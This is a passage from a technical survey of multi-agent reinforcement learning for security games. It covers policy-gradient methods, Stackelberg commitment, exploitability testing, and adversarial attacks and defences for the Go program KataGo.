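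In most of their tests, the moving average was less exploitable than the current policy. Straka and colleagues also found that a moving average of the weights played better than the latest network, and in Ataraxos the average was at least as strong as the latest network and varied less between runs. Some need for averaging therefore remains, but keeping one extra copy of the weights takes far fewer resources than keeping a pool.

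*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines R-NaD's rounds with PPO-style updates. An idealised version of the method provably gets strictly closer to equilibrium every round, but the version that learns from sampled games has no such guarantee. Its exploitability was similar to or lower than that of earlier methods on three benchmark games, and it performed as well or better in head-to-head play at no-limit poker and Battleship.

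*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) extends the reference idea to continuous actions, such as choosing any point on a map. In three one-shot games with known equilibria, the regularisation penalty improved performance by at least a factor of ten. Exploitability stayed high in one of them, because even a tiny deviation from equilibrium in that game makes a strategy highly exploitable.

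### Seven thousand training runs

The largest test of whether any of this beats fictitious play and PSRO is the one by Rudolph and colleagues. They compared seven algorithms on five games, each with between 6 and 27 million information sets:

- liar's dice, with two five-sided dice per player
- 3 by 3 Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's moves
- "abrupt" versions of the last two, in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn

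The experiments tested 50 settings for each pair of algorithm and game, with three random seeds per setting and 10 million training steps per run, for a total of 5,250 runs. The best five settings for each pair were then rerun with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs, because the best of 50 settings may have scored well by luck. All the scores are exact exploitabilities.

| Algorithm | Type | Result |
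|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | General policy gradient | Strongest overall, about level with one another |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a moving reference | Close to the leaders in a few cases, usually behind |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close to the leaders in a few cases, usually behind |
| PSRO | Growing pool | Poor on three games; on Dark Hex it found an equilibrium on some seeds and missed it on others |
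| ESCHER | Regret minimisation | Poor on every game |

PPG is a variant of PPO that trains its value estimates in separate phases. Head-to-head matches gave a similar order.

R-NaD's position is surprising because it has stronger theoretical support than PPO. Yu and colleagues suspect the cause is its inner learning rule, which has been developed much less than PPO. Ten million steps may also be too few for R-NaD to finish the several rounds it needs.

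The result is strong evidence against assuming that hidden information requires specialised methods, but Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are much alike, and the study used only the original forms of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. The weaker algorithms might have done better with other settings, and preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm was still improving at 10 million steps. None of the five is a security game. All are short and have clear wins and losses, whereas a patrol can last 75 steps, with rewards along the way.

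### Why deep regret methods struggle

ESCHER belongs to a group of methods that replace CFR's tables with neural networks, which have to estimate the regrets from sampled games.

Deep CFR tries every action available at each of one player's turns. For a ranger with five actions and 25 steps, that could mean up to $5^{25}$, or about $3\times10^{17}$, lines of play, so the method is better suited to poker than to patrol games.

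DREAM samples one game at a time and corrects for the games it didn't sample by dividing each result by the probability of the player's own moves so far. If ten moves each had a probability of 0.2, the result is multiplied by $5^{10}$, nearly 10 million. The estimate is right on average, but it is almost always zero and occasionally enormous, which makes it hard for a network to learn from.

ESCHER avoids the division by learning the value of each full game history, but the player whose regrets it estimates must follow a fixed, uniformly random policy. A ranger who moves at random follows any particular ten-step trail only about once in 10 million attempts, so the network gets little training data on the situations that matter. All of these methods also still have to store or learn an average policy, because only the average converges.

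### A small test that points the other way

*BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, October 2026) provides ten games of bluffing and hidden information that run on graphics processors. With 10,000 copies in parallel, even the slowest game produces about 20 million steps a second.

Each method trained on 10 million samples, with ten seeds, and was evaluated by its exploitability on Leduc hold'em and the even smaller Kuhn poker, which has three cards. PPO clearly beat random play on Kuhn poker but tended to oscillate. Versions of NFSP that used PPO as the best-response learner did better on both games, though they remained well short of equilibrium on Leduc. Deep CFR nearly solved Kuhn poker but struggled on Leduc.

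This result need not contradict the larger study, because the two tested different things. Reddi and colleagues ran these methods partly to check that their games worked, and did not search hundreds of settings for the best regularisation. Rudolph and colleagues had also argued that tiny games are a poor guide, since doing well in them depends on getting a few probabilities exactly right. A large game mostly requires sensible play in situations that did not come up in training. The BluffJAX result shows that PPO with ordinary settings can cycle, and a defender trained that way could be worse than one trained with NFSP.

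### The poaching study again

In 2018, Wang and colleagues tried an actor-critic method, a policy gradient method that also learns to estimate the value of each situation, in a security game. It did not converge on the 7 by 7 map, while Q-learning did well.

The poacher in that test followed a fixed rule, so the strategies were not cycling, and the lack of a penalty against cycling could not have caused the failure. Too little training does not explain it either, since the 300,000 training games, at up to 75 steps each, may have totalled more than the 10 million steps in Rudolph and colleagues' runs.

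Some differences do look important. The 2018 learner predates the practice of searching for unusually strong regularisation, and the method Wang and colleagues describe used clipped gradients rather than PPO's limit on changes to the policy. The game also differs in having several equally good sweeping routes, which the network averaged, according to Wang and colleagues. For example, clockwise and anticlockwise sweeps of the map's edge are equally good. A ranger who commits to one direction gets all the way round in 24 steps, while one who picks a direction afresh at each step ends up about four cells from the start on average.

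An entropy bonus would probably make this worse, because it rewards randomness at every step, while a good patrol needs one random choice followed by consistent movement. The grid-walking version of rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, and there a moving reference policy worked where a uniform one failed. A moving reference is therefore the natural thing to try on the poaching game, and the 3 by 3 map would be a good place to start because an exact best response is available there.

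### When every step is expensive

Ten million steps of tic-tac-toe take little time to simulate. But the emulated company network that Hammar and Stadler used runs in 30-second steps, so 10 million steps would take about nine and a half years on one copy. Policy gradient methods make the problem worse because they usually discard their data after each update.

Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer is designed to learn more from each real game. It learns a model of the game from recorded play and trains the policies partly on games that the model generates. It can use any policy gradient method, and Holeček and Lisý used R-NaD and also tested MMD. The model must be trained on both players' actions. Otherwise it can't separate the rules of the game from the opponent's current strategy, and its predictions become wrong as soon as that strategy changes. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the error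 of a model trained on only one player's actions grew during training, while a model trained on both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. Once trained, each policy uses only its own player's observations.

On five benchmark games, NashDreamer learned substantially faster per real step early in training than the same methods without a model. Holeček and Lisý name automated cyber defence as a motivation, but none of the benchmarks is a security game. They also found that the model can fail to track chance events, such as which card comes next, and leave this problem open. It could matter for a network defender, whose alerts are largely noise.

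## Payoffs that are not strictly opposed, and commitment by the defender

Fictitious play, PSRO and regularised policy gradients all aim for a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium policy is also the best one to use when attackers can study it. But many real contests aren't zero-sum. A company usually loses far more from a stolen customer database than the thief earns by selling it, and both would prefer no attack to one that ends in an arrest. In such a game, the defender's best policy to commit to can differ from every equilibrium policy, and ordinary self-play may never find it.

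### Why the order of moves doesn't matter in a zero-sum game

In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first as the leader, and the attacker responds as the follower. The attacker learns the probabilities but not tonight's draw. The defender's problem therefore has two levels:

$$\max_{\pi_D}\;J_D\big(\pi_D,\mathrm{BR}(\pi_D)\big),$$

where $J_D$ is the defender's expected reward and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_D)$ the attacker's best response. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026), which concerns networks that keep changing their configuration, uses this model because attackers can patiently watch a network before they act.

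If payoffs are zero-sum, the attacker's best response is whatever hurts the defender most, so a defender that commits first earns $\max_{\pi_D}\min_{\pi_A}J$. If the attacker commits first, the defender earns $\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}J$. These values are equal by the minimax theorem, and the payoff from simultaneous play lies between them, so neither player gains by going first or second. The defender's Nash, minimax and Stackelberg policies are therefore the same. This argument fails when the attacker's best response isn't the worst one for the defender, because the defender can then steer the attacker towards a response the defender prefers.

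### A game in which commitment pays

Suppose a network operator chooses between light and heavy monitoring while an intruder decides whether to attack. Each cell gives the operator's payoff and then the intruder's.

| | Intruder attacks | Intruder stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator monitors lightly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Operator monitors heavily | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The operator loses 1 by monitoring heavily and 2 from an attack. Monitoring helps the police find the intruder afterwards but doesn't reduce the damage. The intruder earns 1 if it attacks a lightly monitored network or avoids a heavily monitored one.

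When both choose simultaneously, light monitoring is better for the operator whatever the intruder does. The intruder can work this out, so it attacks, and the operator gets 2. This pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium. If the operator instead commits to heavy monitoring, the intruder stays out and the operator gets 3.

The operator does better still by committing to monitor heavily on a random half of all days. The intruder then expects a payoff of 1/2 whether it attacks or not. The usual convention, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so the intruder stays out and the operator gets 3.5. An operator that doesn't want to depend on this convention can monitor heavily on 51 per cent of days and get 3.49.

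The commitment has to be binding, because once the intruder stays out, the operator would earn 4 by dropping heavy monitoring altogether, and an intruder that expected this would attack. Standard measures of exploitability therefore rank the equilibrium above the commitment, even though a committed defender earns more from the commitment. The larger-gain measure that Lanier and colleagues use is 0 for the equilibrium, which earns the operator 2, and 0.5 for the commitment, which earns it 3.5.

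The operator also has to know what the intruder wants. Suppose attacking a lightly monitored network is actually worth 2 to the intruder. The intruder would then attack an operator that monitors heavily half the time, and the operator would get 1.5, less than if it had never tried to deter the attack. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) studies a similar risk, in which a ranger commits to patrols based on a forecast of where the elephants are, while the poachers, in the worst case, know their true locations.

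### Self-play converges to the wrong policy

Let the operator monitor heavily with probability $p$ and the intruder attack with probability $q$. The operator's payoff is $4-p-2q$, which always falls as $p$ rises. The intruder's payoff changes with $q$ at the rate $1-2p$. Starting from the best commitment, with both sides taking gradient steps of size 0.1, training goes as follows:

| Step | Heavy monitoring | Attack | Operator's payoff |
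|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 3.68 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.80 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

Training converges here without cycling, exactly to the Nash equilibrium, but that is the wrong solution for an operator that intruders can watch. Each update treats the intruder's current behaviour as fixed, so the operator's learner is rewarded for saving the cost of monitoring but not for deterring intruders.

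Averaging and regularisation don't help, because they were designed to reach an equilibrium and this learner already reaches one. Light monitoring is the best response to any mixture of past intruders, so fictitious play and PSRO would always choose it. With the entropy bonus at a temperature of 0.5, the operator would monitor heavily only 12 per cent of the time and get a payoff of about 2.24. Lanier and colleagues use the PSRO loop to compute Nash equilibria for network defence, and these equilibria suit a defender whose policy stays hidden.

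### When a Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy

For a large class of one-shot security games, the distinction between Stackelberg and Nash equilibrium makes no difference to the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2011) studies games in which an attacker strikes one target and the defender has too few resources to cover them all. Payoffs need not be strictly opposed, but covering the attacked target must help the defender and hurt the attacker. The monitoring game fails this condition because heavy monitoring increases the operator's loss from an attack.

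They first proved that the defender's Nash policies in these games are exactly those that hold the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. Replacing the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's makes the game zero-sum and leaves the defender's equilibrium policies the same, changing only the attacker's probabilities. It follows that any equilibrium policy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other, so the defender can't pick the wrong one.

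A Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy if a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. Under this condition, if a Stackelberg policy left the attacker with more than the minimum the defender could hold it to, the defender could slightly raise its coverage of all the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them the favourites. The defender would then do better whichever one the attacker struck, so the original policy wouldn't have been the best commitment.

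Checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport satisfy the condition because each unit covers a single place, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a marshal flies either a tour with flights 1 and 2 or a tour with flights 3 and 4, and the attacker cares only about flights 1 and 2. The defender would much rather the attack be on flight 1, but covering the first tour too often makes flight 2 more attractive to the attacker. The best commitment covers the first tour half the time, so the attacker chooses flight 1 and the defender gets 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the marshal always flies the first tour, the attacker chooses flight 2, and the defender gets −2.

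The policies also differ when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Suppose one guard protects three targets against two attacks. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. If either of the others is attacked, the defender loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard ignores the first target, because guarding it reduces the loss by only 1, and the defender loses 12.5 in total. Under the best commitment, the guard protects the first target two thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks to the other two targets, and the defender loses 5.

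Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each combination of settings to see how common such cases are. With one attack and schedules that violate the condition, the Stackelberg policy generally failed to be a Nash policy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three attacks, it failed in many games across a wide range of settings. These results are good evidence that the Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy for airport checkpoints, but weaker evidence for poaching or network intrusion, where one attacker may strike repeatedly. The proofs also cover only games in which each side chooses once.

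### Commitments that depend on the past

In a game with several steps, a committed defender can threaten to punish the attacker later for its current actions. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) originally included a theorem that the leader, here the defender, needs to know only the current state, not the past. The corrected version withdraws the theorem because Vincent Conitzer found a counterexample.

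Conitzer's game, with a story and numbers added, has two steps. In the first, the attacker can steal something worth 1 to it and 1,000 to the defender. In the second, the defender can impose a penalty of 1,000 on the attacker without losing anything itself. The second step has the same state whether or not there was a theft, so a defender whose policy depends only on the state must penalise with the same probability in both cases. The attacker then gains 1 by stealing, whatever that probability is, and the defender loses 1,000. A defender that remembers the first step can commit to penalising only after a theft, in which case the attacker doesn't steal and the defender loses nothing. The gap between the defender's losses under the two policies grows without limit as the item's value to the defender rises.

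A defender in a zero-sum game doesn't need this kind of memory if both sides can see the state, as in the fully observed pursuit game. Vorobeychik and Singh identify one other exception, games in which both players have the same payoffs.

Commitment also makes threats believable. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) discusses grim-trigger strategies, which punish a forbidden move by keeping the other player's payoff as low as possible from then on. The punishment may hurt the punisher too, so without commitment the other player has reason to doubt the threat.

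Letchford and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard whether the leader has no memory, remembers a fixed number of past steps, or has unlimited memory. They could approximate the solution efficiently when the leader has unlimited memory and can also send signals advising the follower what to do. Few attackers would be able to receive such advice.

Working backward from the last step, which solved the inspection game, also fails. In the theft game, the defender gains nothing by imposing the penalty once the second step arrives, so solving that step first gives the defender no reason to impose it. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* that improving a single step in this way can spoil a Stackelberg solution, even if the calculation uses the follower's correct long-term values. Their method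 works forward. For each plan the leader might have followed so far, it keeps a set of probability distributions over past events, one for each way the follower might have behaved. It determines which follower behaviour is rational only when the leader's plan is complete.

They compared the method with simpler ones on five small games. The table gives the leader's payoff in three of them after six steps. In Centipede, two players take turns either claiming a growing pot or passing. Match comes from Vorobeychik and Singh's paper.

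| Game | Leader remembers history | Leader uses state only | Working backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Centipede | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Patrolling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Memory made no difference in the patrolling game, as expected, because its payoffs are opposed, but it raised the computing time from 4 seconds to 66. Exact programs that list all the follower's policies exceeded their ten-minute limit on every game by the third step.

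Dibangoye and colleagues also bound the error from using only a sample of these sets. If future rewards count almost as much as present ones, the bound is close to $m\sigma\ell(\ell+1)$, where $\ell$ is the number of steps, $m$ the largest reward in one step, and $\sigma$ the greatest distance from any set to the nearest sampled one. The bound is about $42m\sigma$ for six steps but would be about $5{,}700m\sigma$ for the 75 steps of a long poaching patrol, so keeping the same error bound would take a far denser sample.

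### Which equilibrium the players reach

Commitment can also help in choosing between equilibria. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and two learners could end up at either, depending on their initial strategies. If one person commits to a restaurant, the other's best response is to go there too.

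Letchford and colleagues tried to separate this advantage from the advantage of committing to something that isn't an equilibrium. They generated 1,000 random games with five states for each setting, and calculated what the leader would get by bargaining over the equilibrium, by choosing its favourite, and by committing. When future rewards counted for more, commitment added less beyond choosing the favourite equilibrium, because the players could already enforce many outcomes by threatening each other. Choosing the equilibrium stayed valuable in every setting. Random payoffs are a rough guide to security games, but the result suggests that in long games much of the leader's advantage comes from choosing the equilibrium, which self-play leaves to chance.

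### Training the leader while the follower re-solves

The natural way to bring commitment into deep reinforcement learning is to nest two training loops. The outer loop updates the leader a little, and the inner loop then retrains the follower until it best-responds to the new policy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes identified two conditions under which the best policy in this scheme is a Stackelberg solution: the follower must fully best-respond to each leader policy, and the leader must earn reward only in games against that best response. They found that several earlier methods violate one of these conditions, either by stopping the follower's training early or by rewarding the leader while the follower is still learning.

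Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that in some games, neither tabular Q-learning nor policy gradients can learn the leader's best policy when the inner loop makes the follower respond instantly. In the theft game, for example, if the defender's policy penalises theft, the attacker never steals, so training never visits the situation where the penalty applies. If the policy is lenient for a while, the attacker steals, but the 1,000 is already lost by the time the defender can act, so penalising earns the defender no more than doing nothing.

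Their remedy is to put the follower's learning inside the leader's training episode. Each episode begins with questions, in which the program presents situations to the leader's network and records its responses. The program computes the follower's best response from these answers, and the two then play one real game, the only part that earns reward. A penalty given as an answer early in the episode now leads to a better reward at the end, so an ordinary learner can discover its value. The network must behave the same way in the questions and the real game. In one of their tests, adding a step counter to the leader's input made learning fail because the network could then tell the two apart.

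Retraining the follower for each new leader is slow, so Gerstgrasser and Parkes first trained one follower network against many random leaders, with the leader's answers as an extra input, so that it could respond to a new leader immediately. They tested it on twelve repeated two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with ten rounds each and a memory of one round. The leader, trained with PPO, came close to the best possible payoff in all twelve after about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. An earlier method based on evolutionary search had reported similar payoffs after 1.28 billion steps, though it may have reached them sooner. Another earlier method, which retrained the follower by Q-learning, needed at least 500,000 steps and was still far from the optimum after 2 million on most of the harder games.

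They also used a modified version of the video game Space Invaders in which one player can sell its bullets to a better-rewarded partner. The price settled just below a bullet's value to the buyer when the seller was the leader, and just above its value to the seller when the buyer was the leader. In each case, the learned policy was optimal for the prices available.

The repeated games have only five situations, so a few questions are enough to learn the leader's whole policy. A ranger's policy covers far too many situations to learn this way. Each answer is also a single action, but a patrol's effectiveness depends on the probabilities of its actions, so a program would have to repeat many of the questions to estimate them. Gerstgrasser and Parkes suggest using recurrent networks to infer the leader's policy from its behaviour, but they did not test this, and none of their games is a security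 game.

### Attackers who strike several times

Tan's (2022) master's thesis, *Double-Oracle Deep Reinforcement Learning for Handling Exponential Action Space*, studies a security game in which the attacker launches a sequence of attacks. Three guards can cover ten targets in 120 ways, which makes about 25 billion plans over five steps. Tan describes the defender's choice by the probability of covering each target, which takes ten numbers per step here, and then runs double oracle with actor-critic learners supplying the best responses. Tan reports that this outperformed the other models at larger scales.

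However, double oracle guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. In the monitoring game, if the pool started with light monitoring and attack, the loop would stop immediately because neither side has a better response. A committed defender can therefore rely on the loop only when the Nash and Stackelberg policies coincide, and they may not when attacks are repeated.

### Where the convergence guarantees stop

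A leader can get stuck even when it trains against a perfectly re-solved follower. In the monitoring game, an operator that monitors heavily with probability $p$ earns $2-p$ if $p < 1/2$ and $4-p$ otherwise. Both expressions fall as $p$ rises, and the gradient does not capture the jump at $p = 1/2$, so a gradient learner always moves towards light monitoring.

If the intruder's response is slightly random, the jump becomes a smooth change. Suppose the intruder attacks with probability $1/(1+e^{(2p-1)/0.1})$. The operator then does best at $p=0.68$, where it earns 3.27. A gradient learner that starts above $p=0.32$ converges to this point, while one that starts lower converges to $p=0$ and earns 2.

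Recent theory mostly leaves this problem open. In *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, Zeng, Evans and colleagues (2025) dropped the inner loop and updated the leader and its followers together from one continuous stream of experience. They studied a leader facing a very large population of identical followers, such as a government and its taxpayers, and their method beat earlier ones on several simulated economies. They proved how fast it converges, but only to a stationary point. This is a policy, such as permanent light monitoring, that small changes don't improve to first order.

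Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, proved a bound for a method that keeps a table of Q-values for each player. Earlier guarantees for sequential games held only near a solution, or assumed a follower that cares only about its immediate reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, the error in the leader's values after $k$ rounds is at most

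$$\frac{6}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k+\frac{3\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term goes to zero, but the second does not. $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as the difference that the follower's choice makes to the leader, and in a security game the attacker's choice matters a great deal to the defender. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the second term is 15, although no value in the game can exceed 10.

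The theorem also assumes that both players use deterministic policies and that the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. Under those rules, the operator does best in the monitoring game by monitoring heavily every day, which earns 3. Earning 3.5 depends on keeping the intruder uncertain about which days the operator is watching.

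## Testing a trained policy and the weaknesses that tests have found

A learning curve shows only how a policy did against the opponents it trained with. Anyone who plans to deploy the policy also needs to test it against an attacker who has studied it. The best test is to compute an exact best response to the policy. In games too large for that, researchers can freeze the defender's policy and train a new attacker against it. They can also play finished policies against each other, which is quick but reveals much less about the worst case.

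### Computing exploitability exactly

A program can find the best response to a fixed policy in one backward pass through the game, as long as it chooses the same action in situations that the responding player can't tell apart. For example, if the inspector picks two of the three periods at random, the schedules 12, 13 and 23 each have probability 1/3. An attacker that has seen inspections in periods 1 and 2 knows that a strike in period 3 is safe. This situation has probability 1/3, so it adds 1/3 to the attacker's expected payoff. One step earlier, an attacker that has seen an inspection in period 1 can't tell schedule 12 from 13 and must choose one action for both. Striking in period 2 loses 1/3 under schedule 12 and gains 1/3 under 13, while waiting keeps the 1/3 from period 3, so waiting is better. At the start, striking is worth −1/3 and waiting is worth 1/3, so the attacker waits.

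The method is the same in a larger game, but the program has to visit every state. Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark games have up to 29 billion states, and storing an eight-byte payoff for each would take more than 200 gigabytes. Their code instead recalculates each payoff when the program needs it. It stores each player's policy in sequence form, which in 3 by 3 Dark Hex requires numbers for 6 million information sets rather than 19 billion states.

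The rest of the speed comes from the structure of each game. In liar's dice, every bid is public and the only chance event is the opening roll, so the program can go through the bidding once and evaluate all possible hands together. In the board games, there are 9 × 9 = 81 possible pairs of opening moves, which the program divides among processor threads. The whole calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

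These shortcuts would help less with a poaching patrol game. The players' moves are hidden and chance events occur throughout the game, whenever an animal meets a snare, so the liar's dice method doesn't apply. Sequence form still helps, but a game with $10^{20}$ information sets is still too large to test exactly. Exact tests in security work are therefore limited to small versions of the game, such as the 3 by 3 poaching map, and a good result on a small version is only indirect evidence about the large one.

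### What a trained attacker can prove

On larger games, the usual substitute is to freeze the defender's policy and train an attacker against it by reinforcement learning. Since no attacker can do better than a best response, any attacker $\pi_A$ satisfies

$$u_A(\pi_D,\pi_A)-V\;\le\;\mathrm{expl}(\pi_D).$$

The test therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. Any weakness the attacker finds is real, but if it finds none, the defender may be strong or the attacker may have learned badly.

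Suppose the test attacker facing the hat-drawing inspector never learns to wait for period 3. Striking at once loses 1/3 on average, while striking in period 2 after an inspection or never striking gains 0. The test then reports that the best attacker gains 0, although a best response gains 1/3. In this case we can tell from the result that the test was too weak. The game is worth 1/7 to the attacker, so a best response gains at least 1/7 against any inspector, even a perfect one. A result of 0 would put the inspector's exploitability at −1/7, but exploitability cannot be negative.

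An attacker this weak is easy to train by accident, because a learner starts out acting more or less at random and may rarely reach the situation where striking is profitable. If it strikes with probability 1/2 in each period, it is still waiting in period 3 in a quarter of games, and the inspector has used both inspections in a third of those. The learner therefore reaches the profitable situation in one game in twelve, which is often enough to learn from. In a thirty-period game where only the last period is safe, it would reach that period about once in 540 million games.

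Nobody knows the value of a large game, so this check is usually unavailable. A weaker check is always available, because the attacker from self-play is also a candidate best response to the frozen defender. If the fresh attacker gains less against that defender than the self-play attacker does, it hasn't learned a best response.

The attacker's training objective also affects how robust a policy appears in testing. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of training attackers against a frozen player in simulated robot games. The first runs PPO with the frozen player as part of the environment, and the resulting attacker wins sometimes but has a low overall win rate. The second adds a term that rewards the attacker for making the frozen player act differently from how it would if the attacker were absent. This attacker won much more often, so running only the first test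 would have overestimated the frozen player's robustness.

### Matches between finished policies

Matches between agents are a poor guide to robustness because strength need not be transitive. A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) gives an example from a two-player card game. Agents that were closely matched in direct play were 28 percentage points apart when each played a learner trained to exploit it. Each agent faced only one such learner, so luck may account for part of the gap. The match results also needed many games, because 1,000 games estimate a win rate only to within about 3 percentage points.

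The choice of opponents can also reverse a ranking. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) ranked several ways of training agents for another card game with hidden information, using two methods that do not measure exploitability. The same training recipe ranked first against each of four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models) but near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. Its agents had continued to play fixed opponents in well over half of their late training games, which apparently prepared them for unfamiliar play but weakened their results against other trained agents.

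### The attackers in published security tests

In security games, defenders don't play each other, so a comparison between them depends on which attackers researchers test them against. The table lists the attackers used in the larger tests of several systems described earlier.

| System | Attacker in the test | What the test leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DeDOL, poaching on larger maps | A poacher network trained to approximate a best response | How much a stronger poacher would gain |
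| NSG-NFSP, pursuit on larger maps | A separate network trained against the police | How the police would score on a test that hadn't also picked the best of five versions |
| GraphChase, pursuit | Randomly drawn routes, averaged for each exit | What happens when the fugitive picks the best route |
| OptGradFP, forest protection | The best of 25 random plans | What a search for good plans would find |
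| Flip-PSRO, stealthy takeovers | Hand-written rules and close variants of them | The result against any attacker that learns |
| Xie and colleagues, network defence | One scripted attacker | The result against any other attacker |
| Lanier and colleagues, network defence | Policies already in the attacker's pool | The result against attacks outside the pool |

The tests with trained networks are the most informative, but the utilities reported for NSG-NFSP and DeDOL on their larger maps are still optimistic estimates of the worst case. Exploitability measured only against the policies in the pool can be even more misleading. In the fourth round of double oracle on the inspection game, it is 0, although the inspector's true exploitability is at least 5/14.

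### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The most thorough attacks on a self-play agent come from Go, in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. Both players see the whole board, so Go lacks the hidden information that causes trouble in security games. KataGo is also far stronger than any human, so attacking it is a hard test of whether great playing strength brings robustness.

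Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new network to beat it. (The lead author is not the Wang of the poaching study.) Training worked as follows:

1. The attacker's network starts with random weights, plays against the frozen KataGo, and learns only from its own turns.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see the weights.
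3. It first faces an early, weaker version of KataGo. When it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more before each move.

Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. The first attacker took only 20 GPU-days to train and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It won because KataGo passed its turn when it evaluated the game as settled, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points under the computer rules. Wang's team then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing couldn't change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

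They repeated the training against the patched program. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already well above the best humans, the attacker won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

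Training this attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. An earlier attack by Timbers and colleagues on a replica of another Go program, AlphaZero, won 65 per cent of games at 800 visits, so the weakness is not peculiar to one training run.

Humans could copy the method. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The same player won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Other people have since beaten several Go programs in the same way. This means a defender can't reliably judge how hard a weakness is to use by how hard it is to find. One well-equipped group could do the difficult search, and others would only need to read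 about the result.

### Defences and the attackers that broke them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after the attacker had trained for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo playing at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

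Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds, and the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each.

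| Defence | Wins for the old attacker | Wins for a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | 0% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Training the new attacker in the first row took 6 per cent as much compute as training the defender. The attacker didn't rely on a ring. It made KataGo give away two stones, then used a rule against repeating positions to block the recapture. According to *Beyond the Board*, a separate ring attacker won 65 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. The developer added both attacks to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker that won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

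With search, the defender from the nine rounds was harder to beat than the table suggests. The new attacker in the second row needed less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, but its win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The last attacker from the nine rounds, however, still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. Attack took 18 times as much compute as defence in the procedure.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the ring attacker's success rate was 24 per cent against this network, compared with 70 per cent against an ordinary convolutional one. The new network does judge rings better, but the test used the original attack, and other defences had also done well against known attacks.

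### Why self-play misses the weak positions

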